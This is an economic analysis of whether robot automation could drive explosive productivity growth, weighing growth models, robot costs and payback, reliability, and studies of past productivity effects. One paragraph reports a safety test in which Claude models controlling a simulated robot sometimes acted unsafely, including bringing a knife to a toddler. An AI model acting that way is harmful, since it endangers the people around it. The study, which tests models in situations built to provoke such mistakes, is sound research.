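Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. In his August article, he calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, as would the flow of goods to consumers. Even the slowest doubling time in the table, three years, is a fifth of the fifteen years needed for a fourfold rise in thirty years.

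These rates are also much faster than the simple AK model's. With a capital-output ratio of 2.5 and depreciation of 5 percent, an AK economy that saved all its output would double in 2.3 years. Binder's economy would double in about half that time, largely because it puts no new investment into housing, shops and other capital that does not help make more machines. In Binder's economy, construction would grow from 5 to 20 percent of output and machinery from 1 to 17 percent.

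Binder's article says a tenfold increase in robot costs would not change growth significantly, because robots would make up only 1.4 percent of output and data centres 0.5 percent. But the technical tables show that if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time at current factory hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

The result does not depend much on American data. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with less detailed tables for 18 OECD countries and found an average doubling time of 1.3 years, leaving out Britain and Ireland because of problems with their data. The method was the same, so this does not test its assumption that every industry can expand by copying its existing plants.

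In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder relaxes the assumption that production methods stay fixed and gets doubling times of four to eight months. Firms would no longer need offices, vehicle cabs and other things that only human workers need, and they could build cheaper, less durable equipment. They could also return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery. The maximum growth rate implied by US tables has more than halved since 1947, because industry has saved labour by using more capital for each unit of output. Binder is more confident about the savings on things that only human workers need than about the savings on equipment.

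Construction delays limit how much these improvements can achieve. In Binder's one-industry illustration,

g = a × e^(−g × delay)

where a is the growth rate with no delay. A six-month delay lengthens an eight-month doubling time to 12 months, and a four-month doubling time to seven. Doubling the productivity of capital therefore does not halve the doubling time when new factories still take months to build.

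Saving is harder to calculate than any of this because it depends on people's choices. A model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde gives annual growth of 11.7 or 2.2 percent, depending on how saving responds to automation, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). The lower figure equals average US productivity growth since 1947. Binder expects competition between firms and countries to keep saving high. If two equal economies could grow at his rates, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years.

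### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

The United States is like the two-industry economy that starts with too few machine-builders. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition for 71 industries, assuming that a planner directs all investment toward growth and never lets consumption fall below today's level. In the model, metals and machinery double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities take longest to double because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder treats utilities as the best single guide to the size of the whole economy.

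| Utilities output compared with today | Years at current hours | Years around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Twice | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Four times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Eight times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

These figures leave out construction delays. With a half-year delay, half of output saved and plants running around the clock, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. In the article, Binder rounds these times to four and two years for electricity, and expects total output to take several years to double for the first time.

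Assuming a planner is optimistic, because real investors would have to find out which industries were short of capacity and might be slow to commit money. A simpler calculation in the same part of the series suggests that low investment would not delay growth by much. Total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13 percent of GDP into a self-reproducing robot sector every year, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1 percent.

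Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first, and factories might employ more people than before. Output per hour of human work could then grow more slowly than total output for a while.

### Forethought's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, start earlier, before robots can do all physical work. They describe the paper, from the research organisation Forethought, as a rough research note. They expect physical production to speed up after AI has automated cognitive work, but more slowly than cognitive work did, because building robots takes longer than copying software.

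In the first stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, people do the physical work and AI tells them how. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They get a factor of two from bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best, a factor of three from running every firm as well as the top ones, and another factor of two from office workers moving into manual jobs.

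That estimate is probably much too high, because twice as many manual workers would need more tools and buildings to produce twice as much. Binder also finds less room for gains from better management. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he reports that a factory at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more output from its inputs than the average factory, and he attributes only about a third of the differences between factories to causes that AI could remove.

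Robots replace human labour in the second stage, and factories can then build more factories without people. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would initially double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots. One of their methods compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturers added value equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of two years. They shorten this to a year or less because automated factories could run day and night under better management. But the comparison leaves out construction, which would be the largest part of Binder's growing economy.

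Davidson and Hadshar's other method calculates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that worked three times the hours at twice the speed would earn $240,000. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen the resulting doubling time to between one and two years to allow for building new factories, then shorten it again because AI would cut design and management costs. They are right to give this method less weight, because it values the robot's work at today's wages, which would fall if robots became plentiful.

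*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates a slightly longer doubling time of about two and a half years, assuming that automated factories can copy themselves in two years and spend three-quarters of their capacity doing so.

Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to multiply faster as experience makes production cheaper. They estimate that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, there would be 512 times as many robots after a little over five years. Without any speedup, reaching that number would take nine years. The initial doubling time therefore matters more in the first decade than the rate of learning.

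In the third stage, nanotechnology, very small machines build things out of atoms and molecules. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that physics allows fast self-copying, but they are weak evidence that anyone could design machines that copy themselves as fast and also build power stations.

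### RethinkX's calculation for the United States

RethinkX adds robots to the economy without counting the other capital they would need. In *How much should we invest in humanoid robotics?*, Dorr calculates that 336 million robots would "triple the effective size of the workforce" and raise US GDP by 240 percent, to $93 trillion. The robots would cost $280 billion a year, assuming a price of $5,000 each and a life of six years.

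Dorr starts with 168 million workers who receive 60 percent of a $27.4 trillion GDP, or about $98,000 each. He assumes that a robot is twice as productive as a person, so each robot adds $196,000 and 336 million of them add $66 trillion. But that many robots would do the work of 672 million people. Together with the existing workers, they would make the effective workforce five times its present size, not three.

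The larger problem is that Dorr values the last robot's work as highly as the first's. With a labour share of 0.6 and no new buildings, vehicles or tools, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives

output multiple = (labour multiple)^0.6

Tripling labour therefore raises output 1.9-fold, and a fivefold increase raises it 2.6-fold. Dorr's figure is 3.4-fold. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital were 0.5 instead of 1, even a fivefold increase in labour would raise output only 1.9-fold.

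Dorr's result is possible if the country also builds more capital of other kinds. A 3.4-fold rise would require about 1.9 times as much of this other capital. Binder puts the existing stock of business capital and public infrastructure at about $34 trillion, so the increase would cost around $31 trillion, or $2 trillion a year for fifteen years. That is about seven times what Dorr budgets for the robots. If the country expanded all its capital fivefold, output would also rise fivefold, more than Dorr claims.

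Without extra capital, the 2.6-fold rise spread over fifteen years would still mean growth of 6.6 percent a year, well above the pace of a fourfold rise every thirty years. Growth would then slow unless the number of robots kept increasing and other capital increased with it.

### Energy and minerals

Binder expects oil to be the first natural resource to run short. Appendices to *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimate that the world has used about 500 billion barrels to build its existing capital. Building the same amount again, while still burning oil for transport and other uses, would take 700 billion to 1,000 billion of the 1,500 billion barrels that people could still recover. A world economy five times as large, built in the same way, would need more oil than exists.

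An automated economy would therefore have to switch to electricity early in its expansion. Binder estimates that, with plants running around the clock, replacing fossil fuels with solar power and four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, while nuclear power would lengthen it to 17. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply. Binder agreed and said that batteries can be expensive, so the solar estimate is probably too short. His article gives a doubling time closer to two years than one for an economy without fossil fuels, which leaves more room for the cost of extra batteries.

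Minerals slow growth less, because mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output. Copper is the most important mineral constraint. Average ore has fallen from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to 0.5 percent now, and halving the concentration means processing twice as much rock for each tonne of copper. Binder estimates that mining a tonne of copper would need twice as much capital if the economy were five times today's size, and 3.3 times as much if it were ten times today's size. Higher costs for copper and other metals would together lengthen the doubling time by only about a week.

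The difficulty gets much worse beyond a tenfold expansion, which would take little more than three years at one doubling a year. Below a concentration of about 0.1 percent, copper is locked inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a hundredfold increase in energy use from solar power, which would need 20 billion tonnes of copper, while known and estimated resources come to 6.6 billion. It suggests that better technology could extract the rest from the earth's crust, but the concentration there is 0.006 percent, well below the level at which extraction becomes so energy-intensive. Aluminium looks more promising, since it conducts 61 percent as well as copper for the same thickness and most overhead power lines already use it.

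### Machine tools, chips and permits

Shortages of specialised equipment could hold up the expansion long before shortages of metals do. Machine tools are scarce at the start of Binder's transition, and the first doubling is slow partly because making more of them takes time. Some readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced computer chips would be a tighter bottleneck because chip factories are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required and that the industry could offset long lead times by expanding earlier. He also conceded that he had not investigated this in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of his broader industries.

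This is a general weakness of input-output tables. They give the average inputs of a whole industry, so a shortage of one type of lens or valve does not show up. Leontief's success with steel is only partly reassuring, since he projected demand five years ahead in an economy that was changing much more slowly.

Binder also addresses the possibility that some tasks will always need people. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. By the same reasoning, a fourfold rise would require machines to take over only three-quarters of human work, provided that people were willing and able to do the rest.

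Binder argues that regulation will slow robots down but is unlikely to stop them everywhere, because factories would move to another state if one American state banned robots, and a country that held back would fall behind its rivals in industry and weapons. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a summary of an interview with Binder, describes annual doubling as possible even with heavy regulation. His fastest estimates, doubling times of four to eight months, are less robust because they assume that construction needs no permits.

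The argument about competition is also little help in predicting any particular country's productivity. If robots multiplied quickly in one place with few rules, world output could surge while output per hour in stricter countries rose much more slowly. Binder thinks slow diffusion can only delay the explosion, but a long enough delay would push it past the thirty years in question.

The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. Binder partly accepts this. In the technical series, he calls the usual forecast of slow growth an implicit prediction that full automation will not happen, and he allows that this prediction may be right.

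### Physical output, GDP and output per hour

Binder's annual doubling refers to physical output, such as tonnes of steel and numbers of machines. He does not convert it into GDP, because prices would change too much for the result to have a clear meaning. The fourfold pace refers to a third quantity, inflation-adjusted output per hour of human work.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of manufactured goods and 100 units of personal services, and each unit costs $1. Robots then raise the output of goods to 10,000 units, and their price falls to one cent. The output and price of services do not change. The output of goods has risen 100-fold. Valued at the old prices, total output has risen from $200 to $10,100, or about 50-fold. Valued at the new prices, it has risen from $101 to $200, or about twofold. American statisticians use the geometric mean of the two results, which gives a tenfold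 rise.

Output per hour also depends on how many hours people work. If total human hours stay the same, productivity rises tenfold along with GDP. If half of all workers made goods and they all stop working, productivity rises 20-fold.

Moll and Imas's forecast is for GDP, so it does not directly contradict a much faster rise in physical output. A boom in which factories mainly built other factories would still raise GDP, since new machines count as investment. But the rise in GDP would shrink as machines became cheaper, unless people and firms bought enough extra machines to maintain their total spending.

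Productivity growth therefore depends on whether robot-made goods keep a substantial share of spending. Suppose their quantity doubles every two years for a decade, a 32-fold increase, while the rest of the economy does not improve and people work the same hours. Productivity would quadruple within the decade only if robot-made goods kept a steady 40 percent of spending. To match a pace of fourfold every thirty years, they would need a steady share of about 13 percent. Even an essential industry can fall well below that share. Farming makes up less than 1 percent of US GDP after a century of large productivity gains.

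## What robots can do now and what they cost

Binder's estimates assume robots that can do any physical job, cost $30,000 and replace about four workers each. No robot on sale comes close. The broadest attempt to measure the gap is *What work can robots do?*, a study the AI company Anthropic published on 30 September 2026. Its researchers rated how much of today's work robots can do, then estimated how much of that work robots can do more cheaply than people.

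### How Anthropic rated the tasks

*로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026) reports on a study of about 900 American occupations, made up of 19,000 tasks weighted by working time and employment. Physical tasks take up 46 percent of working hours. Robots can do 74 percent of that physical work, or 34 percent of all working hours.

Anthropic defines a robot as an autonomous physical machine that senses and acts. According to InternetUA's *Роботи вже здатні виконувати три чверті фізичної роботи у США* (2026), this definition includes automated car washes and warehouse arms, but not surgical systems that a doctor controls remotely. The 34 percent therefore covers many specialised machines as well as humanoids.

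The ratings also depend on where the robot has to work. *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (中村, 2026) describes three kinds of setting: spaces arranged for robots, spaces shared with people, such as warehouses, and places where conditions keep changing, such as streets. Anthropic's finding that robots can do most physical tasks "mostly in limited settings" refers to this scale. *Physical AI* (Palihapitiya, 2026), an investor's report on the robot industry, estimates that about two thirds of the 34 percent is work robots can do only in spaces built for them, which leaves about 11 percent of working hours that robots could cover in less controlled surroundings. To automate the other two thirds, firms would often have to rebuild the workplace as well as buy the robot.

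Taxi driving and warehouse packing score highly, while nursing and general repair score poorly because today's robots can do little of that work even in highly controlled places. Physical tasks that robots cannot do in any setting make up about 12 percent of all working hours, and many of them resemble the jobs that Jones and Tonetti expect to need people for decades. Where these tasks are weak links, cheaper robots won't help until robots can do them.

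Robots are slowly becoming able to do more physical work. Anthropic estimates that each year they become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they couldn't do the year before. At that pace, the share of physical work that robots can't do would fall from 26 percent now to 14 percent in thirty years. The rate is close to Jones and Tonetti's historical automation rate of 1.7 percent, and well below the 3.4 percent required for the fourfold pace in their model. Anthropic's figure also measures only what robots can do, and firms may take decades to use those abilities.

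Anthropic's estimates, like Jones and Tonetti's, rely on a language model's judgement. The researchers used the company's own model, Claude, to analyse tasks and estimate working time, robot abilities and costs. Where Claude had no direct example of a robot doing a task, it sometimes inferred the ability from similar work. Much of what companies publish about robots shows them at their best, so the ratings of robot abilities may be too generous.

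### Why so little of the work is worth automating

Anthropic estimates that robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks, measured by working time. In an economy of 168 million workers, the number Dorr uses, that is the work of about 500,000 people.

The comparison is between the yearly cost of a robot and that of a person doing the same amount of work. The robot's cost includes purchase, installation, maintenance, power and human supervision. Packing is one of the few jobs where robots can compete on cost, and they can do 97 percent of its tasks. Factories have used welding robots for decades, and a robot with cameras can make the weld, but the job also involves positioning heavy parts, climbing ladders, reaching awkward places and inspecting the result. Anthropic estimates that automating all of this would cost about five times as much as a human welder.

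The 40-year forecast assumes that robot costs keep falling by about 3 percent a year. After 40 years, costs would be 70 percent lower, and robots would be cheaper than people for 10 percent of working hours. The table shows how long a 70 percent fall would take at faster rates.

| Fall in robot costs | Hours where robots are cheaper | Years at 3 percent a year | Years at 6 percent | Years at 12 percent |
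|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.8 percent | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 70 percent | 10 percent | 40 | 19 | 9 |

In Anthropic's fastest scenario, costs fall up to four times faster than in the past and robots reach 10 percent around 2040. That implies that costs fall by an average of about 8 percent a year.

Even if robot costs fell 70 percent, robots would still be too expensive for most of the work they can do. The other 24 percent of working hours must therefore involve tasks where robots now cost more than 3.3 times as much as people. For welding, robot costs would need to fall 80 percent, which would take more than 50 years at the historical rate.

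The 40-year estimate is probably too long, because it holds wages constant. If wages rose 2 percent a year faster than prices, and robot costs fell by 3 percent a year after inflation, robots would reach the same cost advantage in 24 years. Higher wages would also make robots more expensive to supervise, which would offset some of that gain.

The cost of robot work could also fall without robots becoming cheaper to buy. If a robot works twice as fast with the same running costs, each task costs half as much, a drop that would take 23 years at the historical rate. Better software could achieve this for robots that firms already own. Cutting hardware prices helps less, because maintenance, installation and supervision still cost the same.

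If the historical trend continues, robots would become cheaper than people for about 0.25 percent of the remaining human work each year. In the fastest scenario, the rate would be about 0.7 percent a year. That is about a fifth of what Jones and Tonetti's model requires from all automation combined, and firms would reach it only if they adopted robots as soon as the robots became cheaper than people. Anthropic expects regulation and people's preferences to delay adoption further.

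### Can a robot pay for itself in six weeks?

A simple calculation makes robots look like a far better investment. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks if it runs around the clock.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the robot works as fast as a person, never stops to charge and needs no repairs or supervision. It also assumes that the firm has work for the robot day and night, whereas a warehouse that employs one shift of people saves only one shift of wages.

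The best public figures for testing these assumptions come from Agility Robotics, an American company that makes Digit, a humanoid robot for warehouses and factories. Agility disclosed its prices in a filing to US regulators before a planned stock market listing. The latest version of Digit costs about $200,000 to buy, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Agility assumes each robot lasts five years.

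Agility has not published how many boxes Digit moves in an hour. JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one human worker (cited in Minevich, 2026, *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*).

A more complete payback formula is

payback in years = up-front cost ÷ (hours a year × (wage × speed − supervision) − upkeep)

where speed is 1 for a robot that works as fast as a person. For supervision, suppose that one worker on $30 an hour looks after ten robots, which adds $3 to each robot's hourly cost. The next table makes one change at a time to the six-week calculation.

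| Change | Payback |
|---|---|
| None | 6 weeks |
| One supervisor for ten robots | 7 weeks |
| $36,000 a year for software and maintenance | 7 weeks |
| Two ten-hour shifts, six days a week | 8 weeks |
| Half of human speed | 12 weeks |
| One 40-hour shift a week | 25 weeks |
| $220,000 up front | 44 weeks |

Each of these still looks like an excellent investment, but combining them changes that. In the table below, all the robots need supervision and cost $36,000 a year to maintain.

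| Schedule and speed | $30,000 up front | $220,000 up front |
|---|---|---|
| Around the clock, human speed | 8 weeks | 13 months |
| Two ten-hour shifts, six days a week, human speed | 12 weeks | 20 months |
| The same shifts, half speed | 9 months | 5.7 years |
| One 40-hour shift a week, human speed | 18 months | 11 years |
| One 40-hour shift a week, half speed | Never | Never |

At Agility's price, a half-speed robot working two long shifts is not expected to last long enough to pay for itself. On a single shift, it saves less in wages than it costs to maintain and supervise, so the buyer would lose money even if the robot were free.

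The most important assumption is therefore how much useful work a robot does in a year. Price has the largest effect when only one assumption changes, but a low price can't make up for a robot that does too little. In the table, useful work ranges from the equivalent of 1,040 to 8,760 human hours a year. Cheaper upkeep would help the robots at the bottom of that range. *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), a venture investor's analysis of the filing, reports that servicing a robot costs Agility itself about $15,000 a year. If customers paid only that for upkeep, the $30,000 robot in the last row would pay for itself in three years.

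A robot pays for itself only if it outlasts its payback period. Working two long shifts at half speed, Digit replaces an hour of human work for about $32 if it lasts five years and $41 if it lasts three. Sankar doubts the five-year figure. In 2025 Agility wrote down the value of its equipment, which is mostly robots at customers' sites, by $2.8 million. Agility did not identify in its filing which equipment lost value, but Sankar suspects that older models went out of use early.

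Differences in what people count also explain why published estimates of a robot's hourly cost run from $2 to more than $35. Minevich notes that the $2 figure, from the consultancy Roland Berger, includes the cost of running the machine but not of buying or leasing it. In *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, Rojas (2026) calculates that a Digit leased for $8,500 a month costs $17 an hour if it works two ten-hour shifts six days a week, and $51 an hour if it works a single shift totalling 40 hours a week. Agility compares the robot with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour, so a lease pays off above about 68 hours a week. If Digit works at half speed, that rises to 135 of the week's 168 hours. Sankar also thinks Agility's comparison favours the robot, and estimates that warehouse labour costs $24 to $28 an hour including benefits or agency fees.

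### What these prices would mean for growth

By the same figures, current humanoids fall far short of the ones in the growth models. Working two long shifts at half speed, a Digit does the work of 1.5 full-time employees, at an up-front cost of about $147,000 per worker replaced. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, an economy that saved 20 percent of its output would add about 6 percent a year to its capital, but if robots lasted five years, about 15 percent of that capital would wear out each year. Even if Digit could do every job, a fully automated economy built around it would wear out its capital faster than it could replace it.

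A $30,000 robot would reverse that result even at the same speed. The cost per worker replaced would fall to $20,000, and the economy would grow by about 9 percent a year, nearly twice the fourfold pace. Growth at that rate therefore requires robots that are cheap, heavily used and able to do nearly everything, though they needn't be as quick as a person. Present robots fall furthest short in the range of tasks they can do.

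Sankar reports that the parts for one of Agility's Digit robots cost about $150,000 when the latest version launched, and that Agility aims for $75,000 when it makes 1,000 a year and $30,000 when it makes 10,000 a year. These are the manufacturer's costs, so customers would pay more. The only price Sankar could trace to a completed order was $210,000 per robot, for a batch of five.

Agility expects costs to reach $30,000 per robot when it builds 10,000 a year, but its own plans may not get it to that output. It expects about 800 of the new robots to be working in 2027, about 7,000 in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035. If each robot lasts five years, all those working at the end of 2035 will have been built in the previous five years, at an average of at most 5,000 a year.

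Even 25,000 robots would raise national productivity only slightly. Working at human speed for two long shifts a day, they would do the work of about 75,000 people, or fewer than one in 2,000 American workers.

In October 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the company had begun early production on a California line designed to make a million Optimus humanoids a year. Palihapitiya calculates that at full speed the line would take less than three days to match global sales of full-size humanoids in 2025, which implies sales of about 8,000 at most. A million robots as productive as a half-speed Digit would do the work of 1.5 million people, nearly 1 percent of the American workforce, and the line could add that many every year. A few such factories could noticeably raise national output if they ran at capacity and there were enough work for the robots, but neither condition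 is close to being met.

### Robots at work

Humanoid robots have done very little paid work so far. Agility's Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites over nearly three years, about as many as ten full-time employees would work in that time. The customers include the warehouse operator GXO, the parts maker Schaeffler and a Toyota factory in Canada. In 2025, Agility had sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million.

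Some of those sales are also weak evidence of demand. Sankar found that nearly two thirds of the revenue came from companies with a stake in Agility. Agility reports orders worth more than $300 million from a single customer, for 1,000 robots over three years. But the orders depend on the robots meeting milestones and specifications, and the customer receives rights to Agility shares as it puts the robots to work.

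Specialised robots already generate far more revenue. Palihapitiya reports that Symbotic, which builds automated warehouse systems, had revenue of about $2.8 billion through September. Intuitive brought in about $10 billion from surgical robots last year, but a surgeon operates these machines, and they make the surgeon more capable without replacing them. Anthropic would not count them as robots.

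Investors are divided over this gap. Travis Kalanick, the founder of the industrial robot company Atoms, thinks humanoids suit small-scale tasks in places designed for people, while industrial work needs machines built for a single job. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $1.7 billion investment in Atoms this year. Anthropic's ratings give Kalanick's view some support, since they place two thirds of the work robots can do in settings where specialised machines fit best. The drawback for national productivity is that each specialised machine automates a narrow range of tasks, and firms have to design a new one for every remaining job.

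Automated sites still need people. According to Palihapitiya, Amazon says its next-generation robotic warehouse needs 30 percent more workers in some roles. A warehouse that ships more with the same total staff still raises output per hour, but it saves less labor than you would expect from the number of robots.

Robotics start-ups raised a record $33 billion in the first half of 2026, and companies making humanoids had raised $11.9 billion by late November. InternetUA reports that business surveys suggest robot use in the United States will almost double within three years. Because robot use is still low, one doubling would not have much effect on the whole economy, but several in a row would.

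### Dexterity and reliability

Robots have recently improved fastest at tasks that nobody programmed them to do step by step. Much of this progress comes from vision-language-action models, AI systems that control a robot's movements directly from camera images and written instructions. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models can now handle unfamiliar places, carry out long sequences of actions and transfer skills from one robot body to another.

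General-purpose AI models have also turned out to be surprisingly useful for robots. In the past year, OpenAI's Astra beat the best specialised systems at handling objects, and Google's Argon taught a humanoid to play cornhole, a beanbag-throwing game. If progress in general AI carries over to robots in this way, physical automation may speed up without a separate breakthrough, as Binder expects.

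Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, first with written descriptions and then with control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved sensibly in the written versions, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling the robot. One of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke mistakes, so the results don't show how often robots would fail in ordinary use. But they weaken the argument that a model that reasons well about the physical world in words can also act in it.

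A particular difficulty is the lack of training data. Language models learned from the vast amount of text on the internet, but nothing comparable exists for the movements and forces involved in physical work. Developers have begun to use videos of people as a substitute. The humanoid maker Figure tested this in 30 homes its robot had never seen. According to Palihapitiya, adding human video to the training raised the share of tasks the robot fully completed from 9 to 56 percent.

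That is a large improvement, but a robot that leaves 44 percent of its tasks unfinished cannot yet replace a worker. If it attempted one task a minute over an eight-hour shift, and a person needed five minutes to sort out each failure, the failures from that shift would take about 17.6 hours to sort out.

| Tasks completed without help | Failures per shift | Robots one person can look after |
|---|---|---|
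| 56 percent | 211 | Less than one |
| 90 percent | 48 | 2 |
| 98 percent | 10 | 10 |
| 99.9 percent | 0.5 | 200 |

The payback calculation assumed one supervisor for every ten robots, which in this example requires each robot to succeed 98 percent of the time. At 90 percent, each robot would need half a supervisor, at a cost of $15 an hour. A half-speed robot saves the same amount in wages, so it would not pay for itself at any price. The last few percentage points of reliability can therefore be worth more than a large cut in the cost of the hardware.

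Robots are likely to spread first in logistics and transport, where they already work, because a warehouse can make a task easier by standardising its boxes and keeping people out of the way. Homes are harder for robots than most workplaces, and repair, nursing and much of construction are harder to simplify in these ways. A repairer has to reach into a different tight space on every job and judge by touch whether a part is loose, and a nurse handles patients who move, object and can get hurt.

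## Measured effects of robots and AI on productivity so far

Factories have used robots long enough for economists to estimate their effect on productivity. This is difficult mainly because firms don't buy robots at random. Growing and highly productive firms can afford them more easily, and firms that pay high wages have more to gain from them. A simple comparison of firms with and without robots would therefore attribute to robots advantages that their owners already had.

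### Comparing industries

The best-known estimate comes from *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018), which compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. It found that increased use of robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Robots also raised total factor productivity and lowered the prices of the goods they helped to make.

Graetz and Michaels dealt with the problem of who buys robots by predicting robot use from the work each industry did in 1980. According to IZA's *Robots at work boosting productivity without killing jobs*, a summary of the research, they calculated how much of that work was in occupations that robots later became able to replace. An industry with a lot of such work was likely to buy robots whether or not its sales were growing. Economists call this kind of predictor an instrumental variable, and it gives the right answer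 only if it affects productivity only through robots. As a check, Graetz and Michaels looked at the years before robots arrived and found that industries with more replaceable work had not grown faster.

An extra 0.36 percentage points of growth a year would make productivity 11 percent higher after thirty years than it would otherwise be. To quadruple in that time, American productivity would have to grow 4.7 percent a year. That is 2.5 points above its post-war average of 2.2 percent, and about seven times the 0.36-point gain.

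Even the 0.36 may be too high. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) reanalysed the same data in *Robots at Work?* and found that the result depends on comparing factories with industries that barely use robots, such as education and construction. Manufacturing industries added an average of 2 robots per million hours worked, compared with 0.08 in the others. But factories also differ from schools and building sites in many other ways that could affect productivity.

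They also criticised how Graetz and Michaels measured robot use. The original study ranked industries by their increase in robots and used the rank instead of the increase. This treats a move from near the bottom of the ranking to the middle as equal to a move from the middle to near the top, although the first meant only 0.09 more robots per million hours and the second meant 7.8 more.

Within manufacturing, Bekhtiar and colleagues found almost no effect in the simplest comparison, but a significant one after they controlled for the age and sex of the workforce. In the journal version, *Robots at work?* (2024), they conclude that the effect on labour productivity is about half the original estimate, which would imply a gain of roughly 6 percent over thirty years. For 2008 to 2015 they found no significant effect, even when they included the other industries.

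Excluding industries without robots makes the comparison fairer but leaves only nine industries in each country. With so few, a moderate effect is hard to detect, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that robots had no effect.

### Comparing firms

Studies of individual firms have far more data. *Do robots boost productivity?* (Schneider, 2025) covers 85 studies of industrial robots, 43 of which use data on firms. Many of these compare the change in productivity at firms that bought robots with the change at similar firms that didn't. If, for example, output per hour rose by 12 percent at the firms that bought robots and 8 percent at the others, the researchers would attribute the difference of 4 percentage points to robots.

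This method removes permanent differences between firms, such as a better location. It doesn't help if a firm bought robots because it had just won large orders that would have raised its productivity anyway. Some researchers therefore predict a firm's robot use from purchases by the same industry in other countries. Those purchases rise as robots get cheaper and better, and they have little to do with one firm's luck. However, a worldwide boom in car demand could make carmakers everywhere more productive and also lead them to buy robots.

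Schneider found that studies that try to correct for who buys robots reach much the same results as studies that don't. This may mean that the problem is less serious than it seems, or that the corrections fail to solve it.

Productivity gains at firms with robots can also overstate the gain for a whole industry. Schneider cites research by Stiebale and colleagues, who found that robots raised productivity at firms that were already the most productive in their industry, but had no significant effect or a negative one at the rest. Across the 85 studies, estimates tend to be lower for whole industries than for firms.

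### What the studies show together

The 85 studies Schneider reviewed contain 1,849 estimates. Of these, 57 percent show a statistically significant gain in productivity, 3 percent show a significant loss, and 40 percent show no clear effect. These shares overstate the gains from robots, because researchers and journals seem to favour positive results. Schneider estimates that a significant loss is about 20 times less likely to be published than a significant gain, and that a small, uncertain gain is almost six times less likely.

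To compare studies that measure productivity in different ways, Schneider converted each estimate into a partial correlation:

partial correlation = t ÷ √(t² + degrees of freedom)

Here t is the estimated effect divided by its margin of error, and the degrees of freedom are roughly the number of observations. The result runs from −1 to 1, and by a common guideline anything below 0.07 is negligible. The simple average of the estimates is 0.09. Giving more weight to the more precise estimates reduces it to 0.01, and most of Schneider's methods of correcting for publication bias give 0.01 or less. Schneider concludes that robots have so far provided "at best, a small boost to productivity".

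Robots could be a good investment for the firms that use them even if robot use correlates only weakly with productivity across all firms. Schneider cites a finding that only 1.55 percent of German plants used robots in 2018. If robots raised productivity by 10 percent at those plants, and productivity differed between plants with a standard deviation of 60 percent, the correlation would be only about 0.02. Robot use would then explain very little of the differences in productivity between plants.

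Some of the studies estimate how productivity changes when the number of robots rises by a given percentage, which allows a more direct calculation. After correction for publication bias, these studies imply that doubling the number of robots raises productivity by 0.2 percent. If the number doubled every six years, as it recently has worldwide, there would be 32 times as many robots after thirty years, and productivity would be about 1 percent higher. Together with Graetz and Michaels's estimate, this puts the thirty-year gain from industrial robots between about 1 and 11 percent, compared with the 300 percent gain in a fourfold rise.

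Schneider also found smaller effects after 2007 than before, and smaller effects in manufacturing, where most robots are. Both findings suggest diminishing returns, which would make sense if firms first used robots for the jobs that suited them best. But the robots studied mostly weld, paint and lift. Robots that could do new kinds of work might at first bring large gains again.

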